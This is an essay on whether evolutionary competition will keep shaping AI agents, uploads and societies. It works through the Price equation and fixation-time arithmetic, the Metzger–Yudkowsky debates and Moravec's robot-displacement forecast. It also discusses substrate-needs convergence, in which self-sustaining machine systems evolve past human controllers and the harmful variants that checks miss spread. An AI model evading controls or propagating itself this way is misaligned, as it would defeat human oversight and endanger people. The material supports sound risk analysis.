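# Evolutionary competition among AI agents and societies after powerful technology arrives

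## What natural selection needs, and how a technology spreads

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types survive, grow or multiply more than others. For most of the history of life it has acted slowly, on genes. Current and future technologies, above all artificial intelligence, may let people and machines design and edit minds and copy them like files. Since the 1990s, writers on the future have argued about what would then happen to selection. Some expect competition to keep shaping who exists and what they value, while others expect deliberate design to take over and selection to fade out. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from using "evolution" to mean several different things.

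Farming is the standard historical example of what happens to a group that refuses a powerful technology, or never gets it, when its neighbours adopt it. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi, tells the story roughly as follows. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Foragers had to "migrate, die, or adopt agriculture", and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this outcome if anyone had been able to choose. Assadi considers this account a plausible reading of the evidence, though other readings exist. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn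 out well, since the definition covers only how the world got there.

### Three conditions, none of them about DNA

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and the fitness of parents is correlated with that of their offspring.

That last condition is slightly too strict. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones and height runs in families, but in the next generation height no longer affects how many children individuals have. The population has still become taller. So the trait must be inherited, but the reproductive advantage need not be. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble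 their parents. In short, natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation.

Lewontin was explicit that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter, whether it is genes, other material in the cell, or culture. He was also explicit that selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population rises even though neither strain takes anything from the other. This is easy to forget because most arguments about selection in the future start from limited resources.

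"Fitness" here means the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants, or gains resources, relative to others. Types can differ in fitness even when their members have the same number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of cell that always split in two, one faster than the other. If they start in equal numbers, and one splits every day and the other every two days, the fast type makes up 97% of the population after ten days. Software that takes an hour to copy has this sort of advantage over anything that takes twenty years to raise.

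### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist who had moved into evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is each parent's trait value, w is its relative fitness (its fitness divided by the population's average), and Δz is the change in trait value from parent to offspring. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over all the parents. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) shows that the equation can be derived by rearrangement alone. The selection term is the change in the average trait when the proportions of the types change but each type's trait stays fixed. The transmission term is the further change when the new proportions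 are kept and offspring's traits differ from their parents'.

Suppose half of a population are adopters, with fitness 1.5, and half are not, with fitness 1. Give adopters a trait value of 1 and everyone else 0, so that the average trait is the adopters' share. Average fitness is 1.25, so relative fitness is 1.2 for adopters and 0.8 for everyone else. The covariance between relative fitness and the trait is 0.10, and the adopters' share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one generation.

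That assumes all the children of adopters adopt too. If a fifth of them revert to the old ways, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The total change is now −0.02 and the share falls to 0.48, even though adopters still have 1.5 times as many descendants as everyone else. If this continues and nobody converts in the other direction, the share settles at 0.40, so reversion at this rate limits the practice but doesn't eliminate it. Eliminating it would take a reversion rate of more than a third, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, which cancels the adopters' reproductive advantage.

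*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) repeats Price's result that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 0.4, which gives 0.10 again. If everybody has the same value of the trait, the variance is zero and so is the selection, no matter how useful the trait is.

Some biologists think the Price equation is empty. Frank quotes a book by Nowak and Highfield that calls it the equivalent of a tautology, and both Frank and Gardner discuss van Veelen's comparison with a footballer's recipe for victory, which is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game does need to know this. The equation defines selection and makes no forecast. Frank concedes that it does not contain enough information to follow a population through several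 rounds, which is why the figure of 0.40 above needed the extra assumption that fitness and the rate of reversion stay constant. The equation alone therefore cannot show whether AI systems will outgrow people. The fitnesses and rates of reversion must come from other sources, and most of the argument is about them.

### How fast a small advantage works

Selection pressure is how much faster a trait's bearers multiply than the rest of the population. It can be large, small or zero. If a technology gives its adopters a 3% advantage, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by 3% each generation. For adopters to go from 1% of the population to 50%, that ratio must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.03, or about 155, generations.

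| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 3% | about 155 |
| 10% | about 48 |
| 50% | about 11 |

With human generations of 25 years, a 3% advantage takes nearly 3,900 years to do this. A program copied once a day, with the same advantage per round of copying, takes about five months.

An advantageous type spreads so slowly at first that the change is almost invisible. With a 3% advantage, it gains about 0.03 percentage points in a generation when it makes up 1% of the population, and 0.74 points when it makes up 50%. The advantage also has to last, and Assadi thinks this explains why the modern world looks so little like the farming story. Technology has been changing too quickly for any set of institutions to keep its edge long enough to take over, so most of the visible change comes from choice and imitation. If technical change ever slows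 down, Assadi argues, selection may have time to take effect.

### Replacement, copying and redesign

The number of foragers fell both when foragers died and when they learned to farm. A way of life or a type of agent spreads by replacement when those without it die out, lose their place or fall behind in numbers. It spreads through adaptation by copying when those without it take it up and survive.

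Adoption can change the share by the same amount as selection. If everyone in the half-and-half population has the same fitness and a fifth of the non-adopters take up the technology, the adopters' share again rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The selection term is now zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole +0.10. Someone who sees only the share before and after cannot tell whether selection or adoption caused the rise, even though many foragers may have died if it was selection.

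Replacement can also be peaceful. In Lewontin's broth, the slower strain keeps growing, but its share of the population falls towards zero. A human group could likewise keep its numbers, land and customs and still become a negligible part of the whole.

The bookkeeping above follows people, but it could follow practices instead. Every act of imitation would then count as a birth for the practice and show up as selection. Both approaches are legitimate because the equation, as Frank explains, lets the user decide how to match descendants to ancestors. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language on the grounds that it covers learning and culture as well as genes. Two people can therefore agree that "selection" is at work when one means deaths and the other means learning.

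Business firms are the usual modern example of copying. In the comments on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader says that firms are likely to copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another objects that this is much rarer than it sounds. According to this reader, reformers urged American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control from the 1930s to the 1980s, and few did. This is an anecdote from a comment thread, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that those who can copy a successful idea will do so.

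In deliberate redesign, someone changes the next version on purpose, as when a company retrains a model or a digital mind edits itself. This requires neither deaths nor a successful neighbour to imitate. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on such directed variation, though it may then explain less of the result than when variation is random. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, treat evolution as less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) begins to model this case mathematically, replacing random mutation with a branching tree of designs.

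### Sorting what exists and building what does not

Selection can do two jobs, one much harder than the other. The easier one is sorting, which is selection among types that already exist. Sorting requires only that some types multiply faster than others, and it can finish quickly. A type that starts as one in a million and doubles relative to the others each round makes up about half the population after 20 rounds.

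Building a new complex trait, such as an eye, takes far more. Many small changes have to spread one after another, each depending on earlier ones, and copying has to be accurate enough to preserve the early gains until the later ones arrive. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations for a single gene with a 3% advantage to spread, after which a gene that relies on it can begin to spread. (The 155 generations above cover only the stretch from 1% to half.) Firms fall far short of these conditions. Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent ones, but a spin-off inherits little of its parent's character, so Yudkowsky credits companies' complicated and effective features almost entirely to the people who designed them. Stars are an even clearer example. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but no star passes its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect stars to contain intricate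 mechanisms for burning longer.

A reader's comment under the same essay points out that sorting alone can cause trouble. Microscopic robots might be built to copy themselves until a built-in switch stops them. If an error breaks the switch in one robot, its copies inherit the broken switch and multiply without limit. This takes only one step of selection, and nothing new or complex has evolved. Writers disagree about how much selection is enough to worry about, and the answer partly depends on whether they mean sorting or the evolution of something new or complex.

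### The new competitors, and the main positions

This debate often involves competitors that biology never had, including uploads and AI agents. An upload is a human mind run as software after a scan of its brain, and it is still hypothetical. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own. Copying an agent requires copying its files and finding a computer to run them on, so its heredity is close to perfect unless someone edits the copy. Assadi expects that digital minds able to copy and modify themselves could evolve rapidly if nothing restrained the competition between them.

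A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own position. Bostrom, who introduced the term, lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible examples in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton could alter the course of selection for everyone below it by changing which types get to multiply.

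The main positions are these.

- Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, a message to a mailing list, holds that selection will last as long as limited resources and competing actors with traits to pass on, and that ending it would be like getting rid of gravitation.
- Yudkowsky holds that selection strong enough to build anything complex needs a long list of conditions all at once, and that designers can see to it that their creations do not meet them.
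- The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, expects competition to continue among minds with weak boundaries between them, so that the losers join in what comes next, much as bacteria trade genes.
- Bostrom holds that competition left to itself may lead somewhere terrible, and that a singleton could prevent this by deliberately changing what succeeds.
- Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue for precautions against AI that evolves outside human control, without waiting for scientific certainty.
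- Boudry agrees with them that such evolution would be a grave threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is.
- Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far an AI deployment has moved from a breeder scenario, where humans control which systems get copied, towards an ecosystem scenario, where systems copy themselves and their surroundings determine which of them last.

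## The view that selection never stops

In a January 2004 post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, Perry Metzger compared selection to gravitation. He assumed that resources are limited and that competing actors have traits to pass on. Neither premise requires genes, and Metzger held that companies, societies and investment strategies evolve too.

He thinks intelligent beings will probably design their descendants rather than rely on blind mutation, and that competition will then sort the designs. The car market already works this way. Engineers plan every model, but some models sell for decades while others disappear. Selection can therefore still shape what survives even if intelligence guides most of the change.

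Metzger also thinks that tiny differences are enough for selection to act on. Minds that start out nearly identical will have different experiences, which may give some of them a slight edge, and he argues that this edge grows large through a "compound interest effect". But an edge can compound only if it lasts, and few edges last while technology keeps changing quickly, as Assadi argues in the case of institutions.

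The comparison with gravitation is weaker than it sounds. Selection, unlike gravity, can stop, because Metzger's own premises can fail. There is nothing to select in a world with only one actor, or with many actors that are exact copies and stay that way. Even where selection operates, the outcome may depend a lot on other forces, just as the motion of a feather or a satellite under gravity depends on what else is acting on it.

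### Leitl and Yudkowsky on the Extropians list

Much of this argument had already happened in 1998 on the Extropians' mailing list. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the Extropians as futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible. Most were radical libertarians, which may help explain why a future of open competition seemed normal to many of them.

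Yudkowsky, then a teenager, had written that he could not believe in a Singularity (the point at which artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence) made up of separate individuals. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, asked whether he meant that evolution would stop and could back that up.

Leitl himself pictured an ecology of software. Someone finds the best possible computing hardware early on, and it spreads through all the matter within reach. The programs living on it range from primitive self-copiers to godlike intelligences, and they crowd one another. Once they have converted all the matter, the hardware stops growing, but the crowding continues. Distance keeps the programs from merging into one mind, because a signal from a light-minute away takes sixty billion ticks of a nanosecond clock to arrive, which is too long for such fast minds to wait.

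Leitl also trusted evolved systems more than designed ones. Yudkowsky had suggested that a civilisation could avoid anything like the Y2K bug by running every date through one well-made module. Leitl answered that if that module had a fault, everyone who relied on it would die, and the descendants of anyone with a sound module of their own would replace them. For the same reason, he thought a uniform civilisation would be extremely unstable. He expected that sooner or later part of some clone would turn on the rest and go through them "like a brush fire".

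Yudkowsky replied by listing each side's assumptions. On his reading, Leitl assumed many entities with conflicting goals, some of them out to consume others. Leitl also assumed that evolution nearly always makes the sturdiest systems, and that designed systems are fragile at every level of intelligence. Yudkowsky rejected all of this. He thought morality was part of objective reality, so sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the same goals, as they converge on the same facts, and would have nothing to compete over. He agreed that human designs are fragile, but he thought this was only because humans are slow and can attend to just one thing at a time.

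Leitl and Yudkowsky both pointed to genetic programming, a method that breeds software by random variation and selection. Leitl admired its compact solutions, which no engineer would have thought of and nobody quite understands. Yudkowsky compared them to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters that is stronger in any given section than human work, but upside down.

Yudkowsky had two further answers. One was that some course of action might be so clearly best that every advanced civilisation takes it, such as expanding at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. Selection would then have nothing to act on, because every civilisation would behave alike. He acknowledged that a contest like the one between germs and immune systems might reward being different for its own sake.

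The other concerned Leitl's brush fire. Yudkowsky accepted that in a big enough computer, error alone will eventually produce a program that devours its neighbours. But he argued that the complexity of such accidents, and of the defence they require, grows only as the logarithm of computing power. He gives no derivation, but his reasoning is probably that a blind search making N tries will on average hit on a particular pattern of about log₂ N bits. So 10³⁰ accidental changes might produce a harmful pattern of about 100 bits, and a million times as many would add only 20 more.

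This reasoning holds for a pattern that has to appear all at once. Selection can do much better, because it keeps partial successes. If each correct bit helped its bearer spread slightly, the same 100 bits could accumulate one after another in a few thousand tries. The logarithmic limit therefore applies to the first accidental predator but not to its descendants.

Yudkowsky later stopped believing in an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind would adopt, and came to think that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal. His claim that there would be no competition depended directly on the old belief, so it lost its basis. The logarithm argument lost much of its support, since he had offered it only for a world without deliberate attack, and he had expected no attacks because he thought everyone's goals would agree. His view that superintelligent design would outdo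 evolution doesn't depend on a theory of morality, and neither does the point about a single best course of action.

### Moravec's rocket and the mammals of South America

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and a hero to many Extropians, was blunter about what competition would mean for people. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked him about the social consequences of the robots he foresaw. Moravec said the consequences were largely irrelevant, because the future would leave people behind "like the second stage of a rocket". He said that horrible deaths and failed projects have always been part of the history of life, and that what matters in the long run is what is left over. Goertzel, who retells the exchange, thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate but finds the attitude dangerous. Moravec's forecast that robots will displace people could be right even if his judgement that this doesn't matter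 is appalling.

Moravec gave the forecast a biological model in his book *Robot* (1999). South America was once cut off by sea and had marsupial counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. In Moravec's telling, after the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. He added that real markets are not completely free, so people might have some respite.

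The fossils fit this story badly. Many of the native mammals were placentals themselves, including the ground sloths, the armadillos and all the large hoofed animals. The land bridge formed about three million years ago, and several of the biggest native species survived until about 12,000 years ago, when humans had already arrived and the climate was changing fast. More than a hundred marsupial species still live in Central and South America, and one opossum species has spread north as far as Canada.

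Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2013) found in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America* that the continent's marsupial-like predators had declined before the large northern carnivores arrived. These predators should be Moravec's best case, because they disappeared and cats and dogs took over, but the newcomers seem to have filled a gap they had not created.

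*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) uses about 20,000 fossil finds from the whole exchange to examine why northern mammals did so much better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. It found that southern natives went extinct more often. Northerners did not migrate at a higher rate, or form new species faster once they had arrived. This partly supports Moravec, because the natives did lose, but it doesn't show that better-built rivals killed them. A changing climate may have done much of the damage. The case supports a weaker lesson than his, that when two long-separated faunas meet, the result can be lopsided, over millions of years, for reasons that palaeontologists are still working out.

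### Opting out

Another argument against permanent selection is that advanced minds will lose interest in spreading. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the empire*, argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to optimise what they have than to expand. He predicts that biological imperatives such as surviving to reproductive age will become marginal as motives, and gives a society of uploads as the example. The economist Robin Hanson, who quoted this passage on the blog Overcoming Bias, answered that there can be genes without DNA, and selection pressure without violence or great expense.

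*Transcend Or Die*, a follow-up to Hanson's post by another contributor to the blog, puts the objection more forcefully: "Evolution is not a game you can win by forfeiting." People who stop caring about descendants remove only themselves from the competition. If 99% of a species loses interest in expanding and 1% does not, the 1% will grow to the species' original size after 6.64 doublings, because 2 to the power 6.64 is about 100. If the majority's numbers stay constant, its share of the total will fall to 1% after about 13.3 doublings. That would take about 660 years for people who double every 50 years, and about three months for uploads that double every week.

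A civilisation that wants to stay out of the competition must therefore deal with everyone still in it, and *Transcend Or Die* offers only two ways to do that, changing the expansionists' minds or killing them. Either method has to succeed completely, since any remnant grows back. The result is a universe in which older civilisations force every younger one to transcend or die. They have to act early, because an upstart they overlook for one doubling period has twice the resources to defend itself.

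The argument goes too far in requiring complete success, at least for persuasion. Suppose the expansionists double in each period and the others win over a fraction of them every time. If that fraction is more than half, the number of expansionists falls, even though the persuaders never reach everyone. The same calculation applies to the farmers' children who went back to foraging. But the argument is still right that the persuaders can never stop, because opting out of competition takes permanent work on those who have not opted out. A reader of the post suggested that a singleton could do this work, and thought one likely.

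### Substrate-needs convergence

The present-day version of the view comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry and a few people who have taken up his work. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, concludes that any attempt to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the claim to AI systems comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, and concludes that the only safe course is not to build one.

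AI safety researchers more often discuss "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will want power and resources because they help it achieve that goal. *The convergent dynamic we missed* attributes this to the AI's own reasoning about how to achieve its goals. It describes substrate-needs convergence as an external process in which the parts and programs that happen to keep themselves going become more common, even if the AI doesn't want power or resources.

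*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that selection would continue in any machine system that lasts without people. Chips, sensors and motors wear out, so the system must keep making new ones. The new parts and the code on them vary a little, and variants that are better at keeping the hardware around them running and at getting themselves reproduced become more common. Anyone who denies this, the essay argues, must believe that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. On this view, putting a single superintelligence in charge would not stop selection, because it too consists of many replaceable parts, and selection can act among them.

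The next step in the argument is that most environments that suit the machines are deadly to people. Making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C and etching it with poisonous chemicals, and the finished hardware survives conditions that would kill a person. Today's Earth is also far from ideal for machines, so variants that change it in their own favour would have an advantage.

Human-friendly goals and safety controls are supposed to prevent this, but a controller has to detect what the machines are doing, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with what humans can tolerate, and correct whatever is wrong. It can track only a small fraction of the machines' effects on the world. According to *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, selection then favours the harmful effects that the controller doesn't catch. The essay's analogy is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that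 reproduces inside cats and makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but still can't find and remove it.

The step about quadrillions of variants is weaker than it seems. As with the expansionists, a high enough rate of conversion cancels an advantage. Checks can offset a 3% advantage by restoring the original in about 3% of copies each round. The argument therefore depends on the claim that checks will keep missing the dangerous variants. A reader of the essay asked why an AI could not keep redundant copies of its core and use them to correct any change. The essay's answer is that restoring a flipped bit is easy, but recognising an "error" in a system that is supposed to keep learning is hard, because there is no fixed original to restore. This is a serious difficulty, but it does not prove that no controller could ever succeed.

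Another critic offered India's sacred cows as a counterexample to the claim that a stronger species benefits from using everything for itself and so will do it. The Hindu majority could eat the cows but doesn't. A culture can restrain itself for a very long time, so perhaps a machine civilisation could hold a similar taboo against exploiting the living world. The critic accepted that the pressure from machines' physical needs is real and doubted only that it must outweigh every opposing pressure.

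Remmelt Ellen, who has argued for substrate-needs convergence online, replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolutionary terms. Humans and cows are both mammals and thrive in the same conditions. People also get milk from living cows, while self-sufficient machines would get nothing comparable from people. Restraint would also have to be almost universal, because a few machines without it could keep growing at everyone else's expense.

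The point about time is the weakest of these. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, long enough for a steady 3% disadvantage per generation to take a practice from half of a population to about 1%. If sparing cows has reduced the number of Hindus, the disadvantage has probably been smaller than that, or people have adopted the custom fast enough to make up for the loss. The difference in physical needs is a better reply, and so is an economic explanation from the same discussion. A family with too little land to graze a cow can still keep one if the cow is free to wander and feed on other people's land. If so, the taboo benefits at least some of those who keep it, and it tells us little about restraint that puts people at a real disadvantage.

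### How strong, and how fast

These arguments support the claim that where variants differ in how well they persist, and nothing reliably undoes the difference, the more persistent ones become more common. They don't establish how strong selection is or how soon anyone would notice its effects. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* does give a timescale, predicting human extinction within "at most hundreds of years". Its reasons are that code copies itself in milliseconds, factories can turn out hardware in weeks, and the machines would start with abilities that life took billions of years to evolve. But the essay acknowledges that nobody has yet done the rate calculations.

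The paper instead extrapolates the growth of energy use. If that growth continued, it would heat the Earth's surface past the melting point of lead in less than 400 years. The same calculation would apply to a civilisation run entirely by people, so it is not evidence about selection among machines, and if anything it shows that the growth has to stop.

The strength of selection depends partly on how much cooperation can suppress it. According to *Intelligence or evolution*, anyone who expects evolution to win must show both that no single entity will get so far ahead that the rest stop mattering, and that there is a limit to the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from multicellular life to tribes, firms and civilisations. To get around the first requirement, proponents of substrate-needs convergence treat even a single superintelligence as a population of parts. But a human body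 is also a population of parts, and although selection among its cells can cause cancer, most bodies suppress that selection for decades.

One reader of *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* accepted that a very large machine system, given a very long time, would fill with AIs that exist only to propagate themselves. But the reader expected superintelligent machines to catch errors so well that the effect might not be measurable in our solar system before the sun dies. Among people with no better technology than today's, the reader expected cultures devoted to having as many children as possible to dominate within a few thousand generations, whether or not anyone today wants that. On this view, the outcome depends on how well a mind can foresee and correct what selection would otherwise do.

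## The view that designed minds can bring selection to an end

In the SL4 exchange of January 2004, Yudkowsky answered the comparison with gravitation by arguing that limited resources and competing actors are not enough to produce a noticeable amount of selection. He said it also requires frequent death, many generations, heritable differences, substantial differences in reproduction, and a correlation between the heritable differences and reproduction. All of these conditions must hold at once, so a designer who wants to end selection can leave competition in place and remove one of the others. The argument does not depend on a theory of morality.

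Metzger went through the list on 4 January and disputed every item. Some of the replies are much better than others.

### The exchange of January 2004

Metzger answered the point about frequent death by saying that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and evolve anyway. But a bacterium that doesn't age can still starve or get eaten. If it weighed a trillionth of a gram and divided every half hour, and none of its descendants died, they would outweigh the Earth within three days. Over any long period, nearly as many bacteria must die as are born.

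As with Lewontin's bacteria in plentiful broth, selection can happen without death while there is still room to grow. Anders Sandberg, another futurist, made the same point in a 1997 mailing-list discussion titled *Future Technologies of Death*, but added that resources would run short even for a civilisation expanding at the speed of light. The volume it can reach grows only as the cube of time, and a steadily doubling population eventually outgrows that. So Yudkowsky's condition holds only once the world is full. Metzger also predicted that death would stay common, especially when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones. That may be true, but it assumes that nobody will be able to protect the less prepared.

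Yudkowsky's next two conditions were competing types with heritable characteristics and substantial variation in those characteristics. Metzger thought that any change would create competing types, and that different experiences could be enough to start the process. This is a strong reply for software, though it is mostly wrong for animals, since a mouse that loses its tail still has pups with tails. Copying a running program also copies its memory, so whatever one copy has learned can pass to its descendants. A designer could prevent this by making every new copy from the original file, but would then lose everything the copies had learned.

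When Yudkowsky asked for substantial variation in fitness, Metzger replied that small differences compound like interest. This reply is right about the direction of change but leaves out its speed. Money at 0.01% annual interest also compounds, but it takes about 6,900 years to double.

Selection doesn't spread a trait that benefits those without it as much as those with it. Yudkowsky's later example, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, is a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common as a result. For the same reason, selection between adopters and non-adopters won't spread a safety measure that protects everybody from a disaster, however valuable the measure is.

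Metzger's weakest reply concerns the correlation between heritable characteristics and fitness. He agreed that it is crucial for DNA but expected it to matter less once entities design their descendants. Without that correlation, however, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and there is no selection. Metzger describes redesign, which changes a population through the transmission term. He could have argued more convincingly that designers try to build things that succeed, which creates a correlation for competition to act on. But that argument would attribute most of the adaptation to the designers, as Yudkowsky did. Sandberg had welcomed such a shift toward design. He wrote that careful planning of new minds would weed out many unfit "potential" individuals instead of real ones.

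The last condition was many generations. Metzger asked how many that meant, and pointed out that people have changed animals astonishingly in six to twelve generations, as in the Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals. He probably had in mind the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959. Belyaev's team let only a small minority breed. If only a tenth of a population breeds, a gene found in all of that tenth and nowhere else goes from 10% to 100% in one generation. Natural selection is rarely close to that strong. A dozen generations is also too short for many new mutations to arise and spread, so the breeders must have worked mainly with genes that the foxes already had. The experiment shows how fast a determined breeder can sort existing variation, but it is weak evidence about selection without a breeder.

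Yudkowsky added that natural selection uses up the variation it depends on. Metzger said he didn't see this in the real world, where there are "billions of species". Yudkowsky is right that selection on a gene stops once the whole population has it, but life keeps evolving because mutation supplies new variation. If somebody could prevent new variation, selection would eventually stop, and much of Yudkowsky's later argument is about how to do that.

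### How long a 3% advantage takes

Yudkowsky opened the 2007 essay with Metzger's line about gravitation and objected that it was qualitative and left out how much selection pressure there is. He took his figures from *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which he had posted earlier that month.

A new mutation with a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of eventually spreading to the whole population. For a 3% advantage, this is 6%. The other 94% of the time the mutation disappears, usually while it has so few carriers that bad luck can wipe them out. If it does spread, the time it takes is

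generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population. The figure of 768 generations is for a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. About half of that time goes on getting from one carrier to half of the population, and the rest on reaching everyone else. Population size matters surprisingly little. In a population of 10 billion, the same gene would take 1,535 generations, only twice as long.

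The right mutation can take longer to arrive than to spread. DNA copying makes about one error per 100 million bases, so in a population of a million a particular mutation arises about once every 100 generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations. It then takes another 920 generations to spread.

Complex traits evolve even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to those who also have gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

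These figures are in generations, which weakens them as a forecast about software. A hundred steps of 768 generations, one after another, come to about 77,000 generations. That is 1.9 million years for people but less than nine years for a program that copies itself every hour. A reader made a similar point under the earlier essay, that blind trial and error may be worthwhile if each trial takes few enough resources. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms could design programs of about 37 lines but were terrible at anything much larger, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. His reply concerned the methods of 2007, which mostly relied on random changes, and doesn't apply when an intelligent system proposes the changes and competition selects among them.

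A company can also avoid the risk that a new variant dies out by chance while it is still rare. A mutation starts with one carrier, but a company can install a new program on a thousand machines on its first day. If each copy had an independent 6% chance of founding a lasting line, the chance of them all failing would be practically zero.

*evolution is dumb and slow right*, a later reply to the argument from slowness, adds that artificial code could cross the planet in seconds and enter machines that already exist. Bacteria also swap genes, but they must move physical DNA from cell to cell. The reply concludes that biological rates are no guide to artificial life. This is a fair objection to using 768 generations as a forecast, but spreading code this way also changes what happens to the losers. A machine that receives better code adapts by copying and keeps working, but its old code is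 overwritten and replaced, a difference that matters a great deal if the code is a mind.

### Companies are selected but barely inherit

Yudkowsky uses corporations to show how poor heredity limits selection. Much of a company's character comes from its chief officers, and a chief executive cannot be duplicated when the company spins off a subsidiary. If great-great-grandchild companies barely resemble their ancestors, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations.

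This limit is severe. If selection improves a trait by one unit in each generation, but offspring keep only half of the accumulated improvement, the total after selection goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and never exceeds 2. By contrast, a gene of 1,000 bases lasts about 100,000 generations on average before a copying error changes it. Companies have also had very little time to evolve. Yudkowsky says that even with perfect copying, they would be at most ten generations into their history.

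He also argues that a complicated feature of a company may take hundreds of bits of information to specify. If half of all companies went bankrupt in each generation, bankruptcy would supply one bit per generation. Ten generations would supply only ten bits, enough to pick out one design in 1,024, so people must have supplied the rest.

Several readers of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* thought this understated corporate heredity. One pointed out that companies pass on employees, documents, business methods and computer programs, often including large amounts of digital data. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as what evolves. A third doubted that business plans are copied accurately enough, since the same concept differs so much from one person's mind to another's. This last objection seems right for people, but if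 an AI system ran a company, its owner could start a second company with an exact copy of the management, including the chief executive.

Selection may also be important even when it contributes only a few bits. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms as having two levels of optimisation. The inner level, which includes planning and learning, is fast but can pursue the wrong target. The outer level is bankruptcy, which is slow and wasteful but tests the firm against reality. On this account, bankruptcy limits which designs last, even though people design nearly everything in a company. Yudkowsky can therefore be right about where a company's complexity comes from even if Metzger is right that competition decides which companies survive.

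### Blueprints that cannot mutate

Poor heredity would not prevent evolution among machines that copy themselves digitally. Yudkowsky's example is molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of devices atom by atom. Such devices might copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations, as evolution requires. He proposes making the copying so strict that no useful errors get through.

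He took the method from guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published in 2000 after a 1999 workshop. They recommend that any self-copying device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error will "randomize" the blueprint. The device copies the encrypted version for its offspring, which decrypts it to build the next generation. A single error in DNA often produces a slightly different organism that still works, but with a suitable cipher, a single wrong bit turns the whole blueprint into nonsense and the line ends. With some common ciphers, one wrong bit in the encrypted text produces only one wrong bit in the decrypted text, and the mutant might survive.

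Encryption also keeps most building mistakes from being passed on. If a device is built with a bent arm, its offspring still receive the original instructions and have straight arms.

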